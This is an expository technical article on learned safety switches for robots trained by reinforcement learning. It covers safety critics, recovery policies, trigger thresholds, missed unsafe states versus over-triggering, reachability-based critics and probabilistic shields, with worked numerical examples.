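# Missed unsafe states and excessive triggering in learned robot safety switches

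## What a learned safety switch does and how it fails

A learned safety switch is the part of a robot's control software that chooses, many times a second, which of two controllers moves the robot. One controller tries to do the robot's job and the other brings the robot back to safety. The switch runs the first by default and hands over to the second when a trained model predicts danger. Engineers use such switches mainly where a robot learns by trial and error on real hardware, because a bad trial can break the robot or whatever is near it. The switch can fail by not triggering before an accident, or by triggering so often that the robot never finishes its job.

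The trial and error is usually reinforcement learning. At each time step, the robot's sensors supply a *state* (camera images, the position of the gripper, contact forces), and a *policy*, a rule that maps states to actions, picks an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper. The action leads to a new state and earns a *reward*, a number that is high when the task goes well. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. The robot learns by adjusting the policy to collect more reward per episode. Nothing in this procedure rules out harmful actions while the robot learns.

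In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) describe a robot arm that picks up a USB connector and inserts it into a slot. The arm receives ten commands a second and has 120 time steps, or twelve seconds, for each attempt. A *violation* is an event the robot must avoid. Here, a violation occurs when the arm enters a keep-out region on the motherboard or presses too hard.

### The parts and the switching rule

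The *task policy* is the controller that tries to insert the plug. The *recovery policy* takes over to move the arm back to a safer position. Shithil and Liu trained theirs on 200 recordings of a person steering the arm away from near-failures. The *safety critic* sits between the two policies. It is a function learned from recorded violations that takes a state and a proposed action and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability of a future violation, with less weight on violations further ahead.

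Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, combine these parts with a rule that most later work shares. Write $s_t$ for the state at time $t$, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ for the critic's score and $\varepsilon$ for the *trigger threshold*. The robot then executes

$$
a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
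$$

At every step, the critic scores the task policy's action before the arm carries it out. A high score means danger, so lowering the threshold produces more interventions. Shithil and Liu set the threshold at 0.65 for the USB task. They also added a separate trigger that fires when the critic has too little data behind its estimate, whatever the estimate is.

Safety filters are modules that check a robot's proposed actions and change the unsafe ones. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) similarly divides them into a safety monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention mechanism. In a safety switch, these parts are the critic, the recovery policy and the rule above.

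### Safe, unsafe and irrecoverable states

A robot's failure can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. At that instant the car still satisfies the requirement "do not hit the wall", but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

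The same arithmetic applies to the plug. Suppose, with numbers chosen purely for illustration, that the plug is moving at 40 mm per second straight towards a keep-out region, and that the recovery policy can brake at 100 mm per second squared but cannot swerve. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

$$
\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{40^2}{2 \times 100} = 8 \text{ mm}.
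$$

If the task policy is about to turn the plug towards the slot, the state is *safe*, because leaving it in control leads to no violation. If the task policy will continue straight and the plug is 12 mm from the region, the state is *unsafe* but recoverable. At 4 mm the state is *irrecoverable*, because no available controller can avoid a violation, even though none has happened yet.

A gentler recovery policy that brakes at half the rate doubles the stopping distance to 16 mm, which makes the state at 12 mm irrecoverable even though the plug's position and speed are the same. In general, as Hobbs and colleagues state formally, safety is a property of a system together with its controller and can't be defined without a controller.

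### The two errors

An alarm is *needed* in a given state if the task policy, left in control, would cause a violation. It is *timely* if the recovery policy, started in that state, can still prevent one. Whether the switch was right to trigger depends on both conditions.

| State | If the switch triggers | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unneeded alarm | Correct |
| Unsafe, recovery still possible | Needed and timely alarm | Missed unsafe state, unless a later alarm is still timely |
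| Irrecoverable | Alarm comes too late | Violation follows |

In a *missed unsafe state*, the task policy is heading for a violation and the switch does not trigger while recovery is still possible. Suppose the plug's collision course begins 20 mm out and recovery is possible until 8 mm. At 40 mm per second, the plug covers 4 mm per time step, so the switch can trigger in time at 20, 16, 12 or 8 mm. Not triggering at 20 mm does no harm if the switch triggers at 12 mm. An alarm at 4 mm correctly predicts the collision but counts as a miss because it comes too late for recovery.

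The opposite error, *over-triggering*, means activating recovery when the task policy would have stayed safe, often enough to harm the task. Each unneeded activation is a false alarm, and one may take up a second of the USB arm's twelve. The definition requires harm to the task because some designers accept false alarms on purpose. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) train simulated walking robots with a recovery policy that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region around upright standing. They draw the region conservatively, so recovery activates far more often than the robot would have fallen, and they consider those interventions a small sacrifice for avoiding falls. For such designs, the quantity to watch is the *intervention rate*, the share of time steps on which the recovery policy is in control.

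Other authors define the errors differently, so their figures are not interchangeable. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), for instance, defines the miss rate as the probability that the system fails to alert when the human would have. This definition does not account for whether the alert came early enough for a particular recovery policy to use it.

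### Why neither error belongs to the critic alone

Both definitions depend on what a policy would do, so either error can change while the critic stays the same. Early in training, for example, the task policy may drive the plug into the motherboard from a certain position. A week later, it may turn away every time it reaches that position, so an alarm that was needed there before is now false. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports a related problem in comparing filters. The shape of a hazard does not determine whether a learned policy ever goes near it, and a filter can look good simply because the policy it guards stayed away.

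Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on the recovery policy in *RESCUE*. They ran a simulated arm under OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and saved the complete state at regular checkpoints. They then restarted failed runs repeatedly from those checkpoints. In some restarts the task policy continued as before. In others a fixed script first stopped the arm, put down any held object if necessary, and backed the arm away. Of 66 failed runs, 14 had a checkpoint from which continuing had an estimated success probability of at least one half. When the script was also available, that number rose to 34. In some other test conditions, the script made results worse. Success meant finishing the task, so these counts do not measure how often recovery prevents physical damage. They do show that the time left for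 a useful alarm depends on the response it triggers.

Recovery can also fail outright. On Ant, a simulated walking robot, Daneshmand and colleagues found that 8.7% of interventions ended in a fall. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred. They call this encouraging, since a switch that triggers before the accident could be used to call a human instead. That would help only if the alarm left the human enough time to act. Violations during recovery can result from a critic that detects danger too late or from a weak recovery policy, and a count of violations doesn't show which was responsible.

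Thananjeyan and colleagues' critic estimates risk under the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies, since that is what the robot executes. A state can therefore receive a low risk score because the recovery policy usually rescues the robot a step later, even though the task policy alone would crash. Once the switch has triggered, nobody observes what the task policy would have done, so judging whether the alarm was needed means estimating the outcome of a run that did not take place.

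### Two useless settings and the region between them

The score lies between 0 and 1, so a switch with a threshold of 1 never triggers, and the robot has exactly the task policy's own violation rate. In Shithil and Liu's comparison, training on the USB task without a switch produced an average of 56 unsafe events per three-hour session, and the final policy succeeded in 71% of attempts. With their switch, the figures were 15 events and 83%. A simpler critic with the same recovery policy but no uncertainty trigger gave 35 events and 68%. With three sessions per method, 68% and 71% are too close to tell apart, so the simpler switch made training safer but did not visibly improve task success.

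At the other end, a threshold below 0 makes the switch trigger at every step. The task policy never acts, and the recovery policy steers the arm away from the motherboard, so the robot never inserts a plug. Violations may still occur, because the recovery policy's own violation rate may be low but not zero.

Real systems can come close to this second extreme. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a 2026 paper on filters that take their safety rules from written instructions, the robot tended to jitter in front of an obstacle and fail its task because the task controller followed a fixed plan and kept heading for the area the filter blocked. In block-stacking tests, the filter reliably enforced the required order, but the robot often could not complete the stack. When two obstacles stood close together, the avoiding action sometimes steered the arm away from one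 and into the other.

The *usable operating region* is the set of switch settings between the extremes at which the violation rate is low enough and the task success rate high enough. These two requirements do not conflict at every setting. If a violation ends the episode, as in Thananjeyan and colleagues' experiments, preventing violations can also raise the success rate, until unneeded interventions cause more task failures than the switch prevents. The region may be empty. If the critic does not reliably distinguish safe from unsafe states, or the recovery policy rarely works, no threshold meets both requirements.

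The acceptable balance between missed unsafe states and needless triggers depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with fighter aircraft. A door that reopens for no reason is a minor problem compared with one that fails to detect a person, but an aircraft that needlessly takes over from its pilot interrupts the mission.

### Where the idea comes from

The aircraft example comes from *run time assurance*, the older engineering practice of pairing a controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simpler backup that they can. The best-known case is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which in May 2016 levelled and pulled up an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out in a turn. Its requirements, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues' account helps explain why preventing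 collisions came last. One pilot said that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and a system that is off misses every unsafe state.

The switching rule is also older than learned critics. In the Simplex architecture, as *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes it, the filter predicts the next state from a model of the system. If that state is safe, the filter passes the main controller's command; otherwise it sends the backup's command. Reachability-based control can determine which states count as safe by using the equations of motion to compute the states from which some controller can still avoid every violation.

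In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied a related idea to learning agents. Their *shield* is a filter computed in advance from a formal safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. In both forms, it should forbid only actions that could endanger safety.

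All of these methods need a model, and for a robot working from camera images, a usable one may be impossible to write down. Thananjeyan and colleagues developed Recovery RL in response, learning from data both which states are dangerous and how to get out of them. Learning the switch this way gives up a shield's formal guarantee, which is itself only as sound as the shield's model. Shithil and Liu state that their learned switch offers no formal assurance of zero violations.

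### Switching and correcting

A safety switch discards the task policy's action and substitutes another. Many safety filters instead correct the action, choosing the safe command closest to the proposed one. According to Hobbs and colleagues, correction gives smooth motion but requires gradients and more computation, while abrupt switching can make the controls chatter back and forth near the boundary, wearing out actuators.

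When an alarm is unneeded, a minimal correction is often the gentler response because it barely disturbs the task. But *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* found that, with the trigger condition and safety margin fixed, minimal corrections left considerably more residual hazard than retreating, without measurably improving task success. A command that stays close to the policy's original one can keep the robot's load near the edge of the forbidden region, where the next action is likely to be unsafe again. Retreating moved the load away and preserved much more task success than stopping and holding still.

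## Training the risk estimate that triggers recovery

The designer must define what the critic's score measures before a trigger threshold of 0.3 means anything. What it measures depends on which events count as violations, how far ahead the critic predicts, whose future behaviour it predicts, and what data it learns from. Two critics can correctly give the same state scores of 0.05 and 0.6 because they estimate different things.

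### The violation label

Training starts from a label, $c$, which is 1 for a state that counts as a violation and 0 otherwise. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose a yes-or-no label because it is easier to provide than a graded measure of danger, but the designer still has to pick a cut-off. In their simulated block task, a gripper must lift a red block out from among others, and a violation occurs when any block tilts by 15 degrees or more. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a similar task but allow the robot to touch, push and tilt the neighbouring blocks. They count a block as fallen only when it leans to within one radian of the ground, which is about 33 degrees from upright. A nudge that tilts a block by 20 degrees before it settles is therefore a violation under the first label but not the second.

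Labels can also be wrong. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' experiments with a physical surgical arm, a neural network detected collisions from sensor readings and joint positions. Any collision such a network misses enters the training data as a safe state, and the critic may then miss the same danger later.

### The critic's equation

The label marks only the violation itself, but a switch needs a warning beforehand. Recovery RL's critic gets one from a Bellman equation, a standard tool in reinforcement learning that defines the value of one step through the value of the next:

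$$
Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big].
$$

If the current state is a violation, $c_t$ is 1, the second term is 0 and the score is 1. Otherwise, the score is the expected score at the next step multiplied by $\gamma$, a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that may follow the action and the actions the policy may take there. The factor $(1 - c_t)$ is included because a violation ends the episode. Without it, the score could exceed 1, because a robot resting inside a keep-out region would add a new violation at every step.

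With $\gamma = 1$, the score would be the probability that a violation ever happens. With a smaller $\gamma$, it also depends on how soon the violation would happen. At $\gamma = 0.8$, a violation that is certain to happen in five steps scores 0.33, and so does a 41% chance of a violation at the next step. The threshold is therefore not a tolerated accident probability.

Nobody can compute the expectation exactly for a real robot, so the critic is a neural network that learns from recorded *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the label. The training program computes the right-hand side of the equation using the network's estimate for the next step, then adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the two sides. Over many repetitions, high scores spread from the recorded violations to earlier states. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the scores of the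 states leading to an inevitable violation approach 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, working backwards from the violation.

The network learns partly from its own risk estimates, so errors in some estimates can spread to others. Thananjeyan and colleagues stabilize training by computing the training target with a slowly changing copy of the network. They also train two critics and use the higher risk score, which should reduce missed dangers but cause some unneeded alarms.

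### How far ahead to look

If the policy is certain to cause a violation exactly $d$ steps from now, the score is $\gamma^d$. The switch triggers once this exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$, which happens when

$$
d < \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma}.
$$

For a threshold of 0.3, the right-hand side is 5.4 when $\gamma = 0.8$ and 23.5 when $\gamma = 0.95$. The first switch triggers 5 steps before the violation and the second 23 steps before it. For the USB plug from the previous section, moving at 40 mm per second with ten commands a second, this gives:

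| Discount factor | First alarm | Time left | Distance left | Weakest braking that still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 steps ahead | 0.5 s | 20 mm | 40 mm/s² |
| 0.95 | 23 steps ahead | 2.3 s | 92 mm | about 9 mm/s² |

The shorter warning is enough for either of the recovery policies in the earlier example, which brake at 100 and 50 mm per second squared. A very gentle policy that brakes at 20 mm per second squared needs 40 mm to stop, so it works only with the longer warning. A human operator might also be able to take over in 2.3 seconds, but probably not in half a second.

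The discount applies per step, so the same $\gamma$ gives a shorter warning on a faster controller. On a walking robot that receives 50 commands a second, five steps last a tenth of a second. Keeping the half-second warning requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.956.

The longer warning causes the most false alarms when the task policy might still avoid a violation. Suppose the plug always approaches the keep-out region head-on, and the critic predicts the task policy's own behaviour. In half of the attempts, the policy turns towards the slot when the plug is 20 mm from the region, and in the other half it continues straight. Beyond 20 mm, the probability of a violation is one half, so the score is $0.5\gamma^d$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the score passes 0.3 at 36 mm, nine steps away, and the switch interrupts every attempt, including those that would have turned. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the score stays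 below 0.3 until the plug reaches 20 mm. At that distance, the proposed action either turns or continues straight, and only continuing straight scores 0.33 and triggers recovery. The shorter look-ahead prevents the same collisions without the false alarms, provided that the recovery policy can stop within 20 mm.

Thananjeyan and colleagues saw a broader version of this problem when they mapped their pretrained critic's scores over three navigation tasks. A higher $\gamma$ made the estimated risk increase more gradually towards the obstacles, which gives earlier warning, but too high a value spread high estimates over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to distinguish.

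One way this can happen is that small risks add up. Take a task policy with a 1% chance of causing a violation at each step, wherever the robot is. The Bellman equation then gives

$$
Q = \frac{0.01\,\gamma}{1 - 0.99\,\gamma},
$$

which is 0.04 for $\gamma = 0.8$, 0.16 for 0.95 and 0.50 for 0.99. With a threshold of 0.3, the last critic triggers everywhere, although 99 out of 100 next steps are harmless.

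By this measure, the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned give little warning. Their discount factors range from 0.5 to 0.85. Combined with the threshold they chose for each task, these correspond to two to eight steps of warning when the robot is certain to reach a violation.

### Learning from recorded violations

The critic learns by spreading risk backwards from violations to earlier states, so it needs examples of violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore *pretrained* it, along with the recovery policy, before the robot attempted its task. For the navigation tasks, they placed the simulated robot at random and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For the block task, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to its commands at close range, so that blocks were likely to topple. These recordings don't need to show the task being completed. The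 block task's 20,000 transitions included 363 with violations, and the physical robot's 6,000 included 649. The critic then kept learning from the robot's own experience.

Recordings made with one controller can train a critic for another, because the equation takes only the immediate outcome from the recording and takes the next action from the policy under evaluation. A data set full of deliberate crashes therefore doesn't by itself make the critic overestimate risk. The critic is less reliable when the recordings contain no example of that next action, because the network then has to extrapolate its risk from other examples.

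On the block task, performance was much worse without pretraining. That experiment removed pretraining from both the critic and the recovery policy, so it can't show how much of the drop was due to the critic. Performance fell far less when Thananjeyan and colleagues kept the pretraining but stopped updating the critic and recovery policy afterwards. Pretraining on 1,000 transitions still worked well, but smaller data sets did not. If violations were as common in the 1,000-transition set as in the full one, it would have held only about 18 of them.

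Pretraining did not make the critic reliable on the physical robot, where it had to judge risk from small camera images. Every violation there happened while the recovery policy was inactive, so the switch had missed them all. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck in that task.

### Whose future the critic predicts

The next action in the Bellman equation has to come from some policy, and a poor policy makes states look more dangerous than they would under a better one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a learner driver who runs off a narrow road several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, when the danger came from the driver's lack of skill. If the driver then avoids narrow roads, they never gather the experience that would correct the belief.

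A critic trained on a poor task policy can get stuck in the same way. It gives high risk scores to states that a better policy would handle, so the switch keeps the robot away from them and the robot collects no new data that would lower the scores. The switch therefore continues to over-trigger even as the task policy improves elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues direct this criticism at Recovery RL, saying that its critic rates the task policy. The critic actually rates the task and recovery policies together, which weakens the criticism. It still applies, though, because a badly trained task policy acts whenever the critic's score is below the threshold.

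Zhang and colleagues instead score an action by what would happen if the recovery policy took over immediately afterwards. This score doesn't depend on the task policy, so the task policy's poor performance early in training can't inflate the risk estimate. They prove that, at the same threshold, a critic for the best possible recovery policy permits every action that a critic for the task policy permits, and possibly more.

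They also derive a threshold for the case where the outcome of every action is certain and every irrecoverable state (which they call a *dead end*) leads to a violation within $H$ steps. A perfect critic for the best recovery policy would score an action 0 if it keeps the robot recoverable and at least $\gamma^H$ if it leads into a dead end. A threshold just below $\gamma^H$ therefore blocks every action that leads into a dead end and no others. For the plug, braking at 100 mm per second squared from 40 mm per second takes 0.4 seconds, so a plug in a dead end collides within about four steps. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the threshold would be just below $0.8^4$, or about 0.41.

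A long look-ahead has no downside in this ideal case, because recoverable states score 0 whatever the value of $\gamma$. Real robots slip and their sensors are noisy, so even the best recovery policy has some chance of failing from an apparently safe state. The switch also has little margin for error, since it triggers at the last moment when recovery can still succeed. If the critic overestimates how well the recovery policy works, the switch triggers too late.

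To make such errors less likely, Zhang and colleagues train the critic without computing scores for actions absent from the recordings. They report better task performance and fewer violations than earlier methods on continuous control tasks.

### Scoring whether any controller could stay safe

Reachability analysis, which the previous section introduced as a way of computing safe states from equations of motion, can also supply the target for a learned critic. Nakamura and colleagues use a version in which high values mean safety. With the sign reversed so that a high score means danger, it reads

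$$
D(s) = \max\Big\{ g(s),\; \min_{a} D(s') \Big\}.
$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $g(s)$ measures how far the state lies inside the forbidden region, with negative values for states outside it. The minimum selects the safest available action at every step, and the outer maximum keeps the highest value of $g$ along the resulting path. A positive score therefore means the state is irrecoverable.

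In the plug example, the safest action is to brake, which takes 8 mm. If the plug starts 12 mm from the region, it stops with 4 mm to spare, and its score is −4. If it starts 4 mm away, it stops 4 mm inside the region, and its score is +4. The boundary is at 0, and a designer who wants a 2 mm reserve can set the threshold at −2. The equation doesn't include the task policy, so a clumsy policy cannot raise the score. If the critic were exact, a switch that triggered only on actions leading to positive scores would produce no unneeded alarms.

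Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, aim for a similar boundary with ordinary reinforcement learning. The usual approach would reward the robot for staying safe and subtract a fixed penalty for a violation, but discounting shrinks distant penalties. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step, the penalty is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and a violation is unavoidable in ten steps. The discounted rewards total 8.0 and the discounted penalty is 6.0, so the state has a positive value of 2.0 and looks acceptable even though a violation is certain.

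Sue and colleagues instead make the penalty grow with the time step $t$ at which the violation occurs:

$$
\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{t}(1-\gamma)}.
$$

The growth cancels the discount, so in the example, counting time from the doomed state, the penalty is always worth 20 points, the same as an endless stream of the highest safe reward. The doomed state's value becomes −12. In theory, irrecoverable states fall below 0 and safe states above it, which should prevent alarms that come too late. But the penalty can become very large. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it is about 9,400 at step 120, and Sue and colleagues have to limit episode length to keep it bounded.

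In a simulation of an object moving along a line, the learned boundary at 0 lay entirely inside the exact safe region, so the filter missed no irrecoverable states but blocked some safe ones. In a simulated driving task whose shortest route crossed a forbidden area, the filter needed a threshold tuned well into the safe side. The filtered policy then had no violations and an average reward of 7.1. The unfiltered policy averaged 46.4 but completed only 1.7% of its episodes safely.

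The gap between theory and practice was widest on hardware, a soft silicone limb that had to keep its bend within 30 degrees. The critic was trained in a simulator with a typical error of about 15 degrees. Higher critic values mean more danger, and the threshold had to be lowered from the theoretical 0 to −90 before the filter kept the limb within its limit. The paper describes the result as very conservative. How well the reward design separates doomed states from safe ones depends on how well the critic has learned the robot's real behaviour.

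### Reachability from camera images

For hazards such as spilling, nobody can write down the equations of motion or measure the distance to the forbidden region. Nakamura and colleagues replace the equations with a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them. They replace the distance, $g$, with a classifier trained on images labelled as safe or failed. The critic then learns from futures that the world model predicts, so this stage requires no further accidents.

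The first test of the method used a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The image-based critic wrongly classified 1.4% of the truly irrecoverable states as safe, compared with 5% for a critic with direct access to the car's position. The image-based critic also raised more false alarms, on 2.7% of the truly safe states compared with 1%. These percentages count all states equally, including many that a particular task policy would never visit.

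When Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model only on data in which the car drove straight or turned left, the critic marked states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. The critic can account for an escape manoeuvre only if the data contained it. Gaps in the recorded actions can therefore cause over-triggering as well as missed dangers.

The simulated block task allows a more direct comparison with discounted risk. Nakamura and colleagues trained a critic of the Recovery RL kind on the same world model. Both critics assumed that a safety policy would act next, so the difference lies mainly in the form of the score. Over 50 starting positions, the results were:

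| Switch | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Discounted risk, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Discounted risk, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 28% and 20% is four runs and could be chance. The 35 unfinished runs at the lower risk threshold are much harder to explain by chance. Lowering the threshold slightly made a working switch over-trigger most of the time and barely reduced violations. The comparison includes only one threshold for the reachability critic, so it doesn't show that this critic is less sensitive to the threshold.

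On hardware, the task was to lift an open bag of sweets. The training data was 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. A policy that had learned a bad grasp spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the switch and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the switch, which suggests that the switch did not interfere with it. The switch failed to prevent spills with two of the stiffer bags from a different brand, and with one it triggered before the spill but too late to stop it.

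### Labels taken from the outcome of a run

A critic can also learn without a Bellman equation, by recording what happened after each state and training a classifier to predict it. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAC-Loco* for a four-legged robot that people push and pull. They ran the task policy in simulation and stored the 150 time steps before every fall, which is three seconds at the robot's 50 commands a second. They then restarted the simulation from the stored states with the recovery policy in control, and labelled each state by whether the robot recovered.

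This label directly measures whether an alarm in that state would come in time for the robot's actual recovery policy to work. It should reduce the misses that occur when a critic predicts a fall correctly but too late. However, it does not measure whether the alarm is needed. If recovery is sure to succeed, the state counts as low risk even when the task policy is about to fall, so the switch does not trigger until recovery becomes doubtful. The threshold therefore has to be strict. In most of their simulations, the robot switched when the estimated chance of a failed recovery exceeded 10%.

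The baseline for the critic was a simple rule that triggered recovery whenever the body rolled or pitched faster than one radian per second. Under forces of 300 to 600 newtons, the robot stayed up 90.8% of the time with the critic and 68.4% with the rule. Under weaker forces, both exceeded 99%, but the rule used about a fifth more motor power, which may reflect unneeded recoveries. On a physical robot, the complete system did not fall when a person tried to pull it over with a rope, but that test did not separate the critic's contribution from the recovery policy's.

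*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) instead labels a state unsafe if the robot fails within the next $H$ steps. It gives training examples less weight when the failure is more distant, whereas Recovery RL discounts the score itself. If every recorded run from a state ends in a fall 20 steps later, within the $H$-step window, a classifier trained on these labels alone learns a risk of 1 regardless of the weight, while Recovery RL's score at $\gamma = 0.8$ would be about 0.01. If only some runs end in a fall, the lower weight on those runs lowers the learned risk.

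A critic that considers a window of future steps misses fewer unsafe states than one that considers only the next step, provided the window isn't too long. Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground and tested it under stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground. A window of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. Performance tended to fall with 50 steps, which they attribute to the critic being harder to train and too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. Their filter corrects actions instead of switching to a separate recovery policy, so the best window for a switch may be different.

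Once training has made falls rare, nearly all new data is safe, and the critic can lose its ability to recognize danger. Ju and colleagues also keep unsafe examples in a separate store and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it to reduce missed dangers.

This remedy can raise the risk scores of safe states. If 1% of states precede a fall but half of every batch comes from the unsafe store, a classifier without other corrections learns to score a true risk of 1% as 50%. The store may also hold falls from early in training, in states that the current policy handles well, which can make the classifier overestimate the risk there. A designer who rebalances the data has to choose the threshold afterwards, on runs with a realistic share of failures.

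## Computing a shield from a model of the robot

A safety critic learns its risk scores from recorded violations. If the designer has a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action, a program can calculate the risk instead, before the robot has had any accidents. A shield then permits only actions whose risk passes a test.

### The model and the risk calculation

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It lists the robot's possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on $s$ and $a$, not on how the robot reached $s$. The designer marks some states as violations.

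Write $R(s,a)$ for the probability that the robot ever reaches a violation if it takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Then

$$
R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} R(s',a'),
$$

with $R$ fixed at 1 in violation states. This is the Recovery RL critic's equation without the discount factor, and with the safest next action in place of the policy's own. The program starts with a risk of 0 everywhere else and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. The *survival probability* of an action is $1 - R(s,a)$. For example, an action has a survival probability of 0.95 if it leads to certain disaster 5% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot in a state where it can stay safe for certain.

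This calculation, like Zhang and colleagues' critic, does not use the task policy, so the same shield can supervise a trained policy or one that acts at random.

### Three tests for an action

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) compares several tests. The *classical shield* permits only the actions with the lowest risk in the current state. If one action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, however small.

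The *multiplicative shield* relaxes this with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. It permits an action if

$$
\delta \, R(s,a) \le \min_{a'} R(s,a'),
$$

so an action may be up to $1/\delta$ times as risky as the safest one. At $\delta = 1$ this is the classical shield, and at $\delta = 0$ it permits everything.

The *additive shield* permits an action if its risk is within a fixed slack, $\kappa$, of the lowest available risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses this test when no action meets its main safety requirement. In that paper's version, an action passes if its survival probability is at least the highest available survival probability minus $\kappa$.

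Suppose a robot can choose between three actions with survival probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80:

| Survival | Risk | Classical | Additive, slack 0.05 | Additive, slack 0.03 | Multiplicative, $\delta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Blocked | Permitted | Blocked | Permitted |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

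With a slack of 0.05, the cut-off is a survival probability of 0.94, and two actions meet it. Reducing the slack to 0.03 raises the cut-off to 0.96, and only the first action meets it.

The two relaxations differ most when the safest action has no risk. The multiplicative shield then blocks every risky action for any $\delta$ above 0, because any multiple of zero risk is still zero. Every benchmark that Heck and colleagues used could be completed without risk, and their multiplicative shield behaved exactly like the classical one.

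Both relaxations compare an action with the safest alternative, so they always permit at least one action. They also permit very dangerous actions when every action is dangerous. If the survival probabilities were 0.60, 0.57 and 0.30, a slack of 0.05 would again permit two actions, one with a 43% risk.

### A limit at each step does not limit the whole run

Heck and colleagues use a small model to show how permitted risks add up. Read as a robot's route, it has three stages. At each of the first two, the robot can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of a violation or a detour with none. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. Suppose the designer tolerates a 20% risk for the whole run:

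| Route | Risk of the whole run |
|---|---|
| Two detours | 10% |
| One shortcut | 19% |
| Two shortcuts | 27.1% |

The robot can take either shortcut without exceeding the limit, but not both. At each of the first two stages, the shortcut has a risk of 0.19 and the detour 0.10. An additive shield with a slack of 0.10 permits both shortcuts, so the robot exceeds the limit. With a slack of 0.08, the shield blocks both, although one would be acceptable. No fixed slack works, because the second shortcut is acceptable only if the robot did not take the first.

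A slack of $\kappa$ over $T$ steps can raise the risk of a run by up to $T\kappa$ above the lowest achievable risk. For the USB arm's 120 steps, a slack of 0.03 gives a bound of 3.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing an added risk below 0.05 would require a slack of about 0.0004.

The multiplicative shield has the same weakness. For every $\delta$ and every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct two models. In one, the shield permits an action after which no later choice of actions can keep the run within the limit. In the other, it blocks an action even though every policy would have stayed within the limit. A designer therefore can't choose a $\delta$ that avoids both errors without knowing the model the shield will run on.

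### Safety against permissiveness

A shield that records the robot's earlier choices can do better on the route with shortcuts. It can track the extra risk taken so far and permit only the safest actions once the allowance is used up. Heck and colleagues call this an *optimistic shield*. With a limit of 20%, it permits either shortcut but not both.

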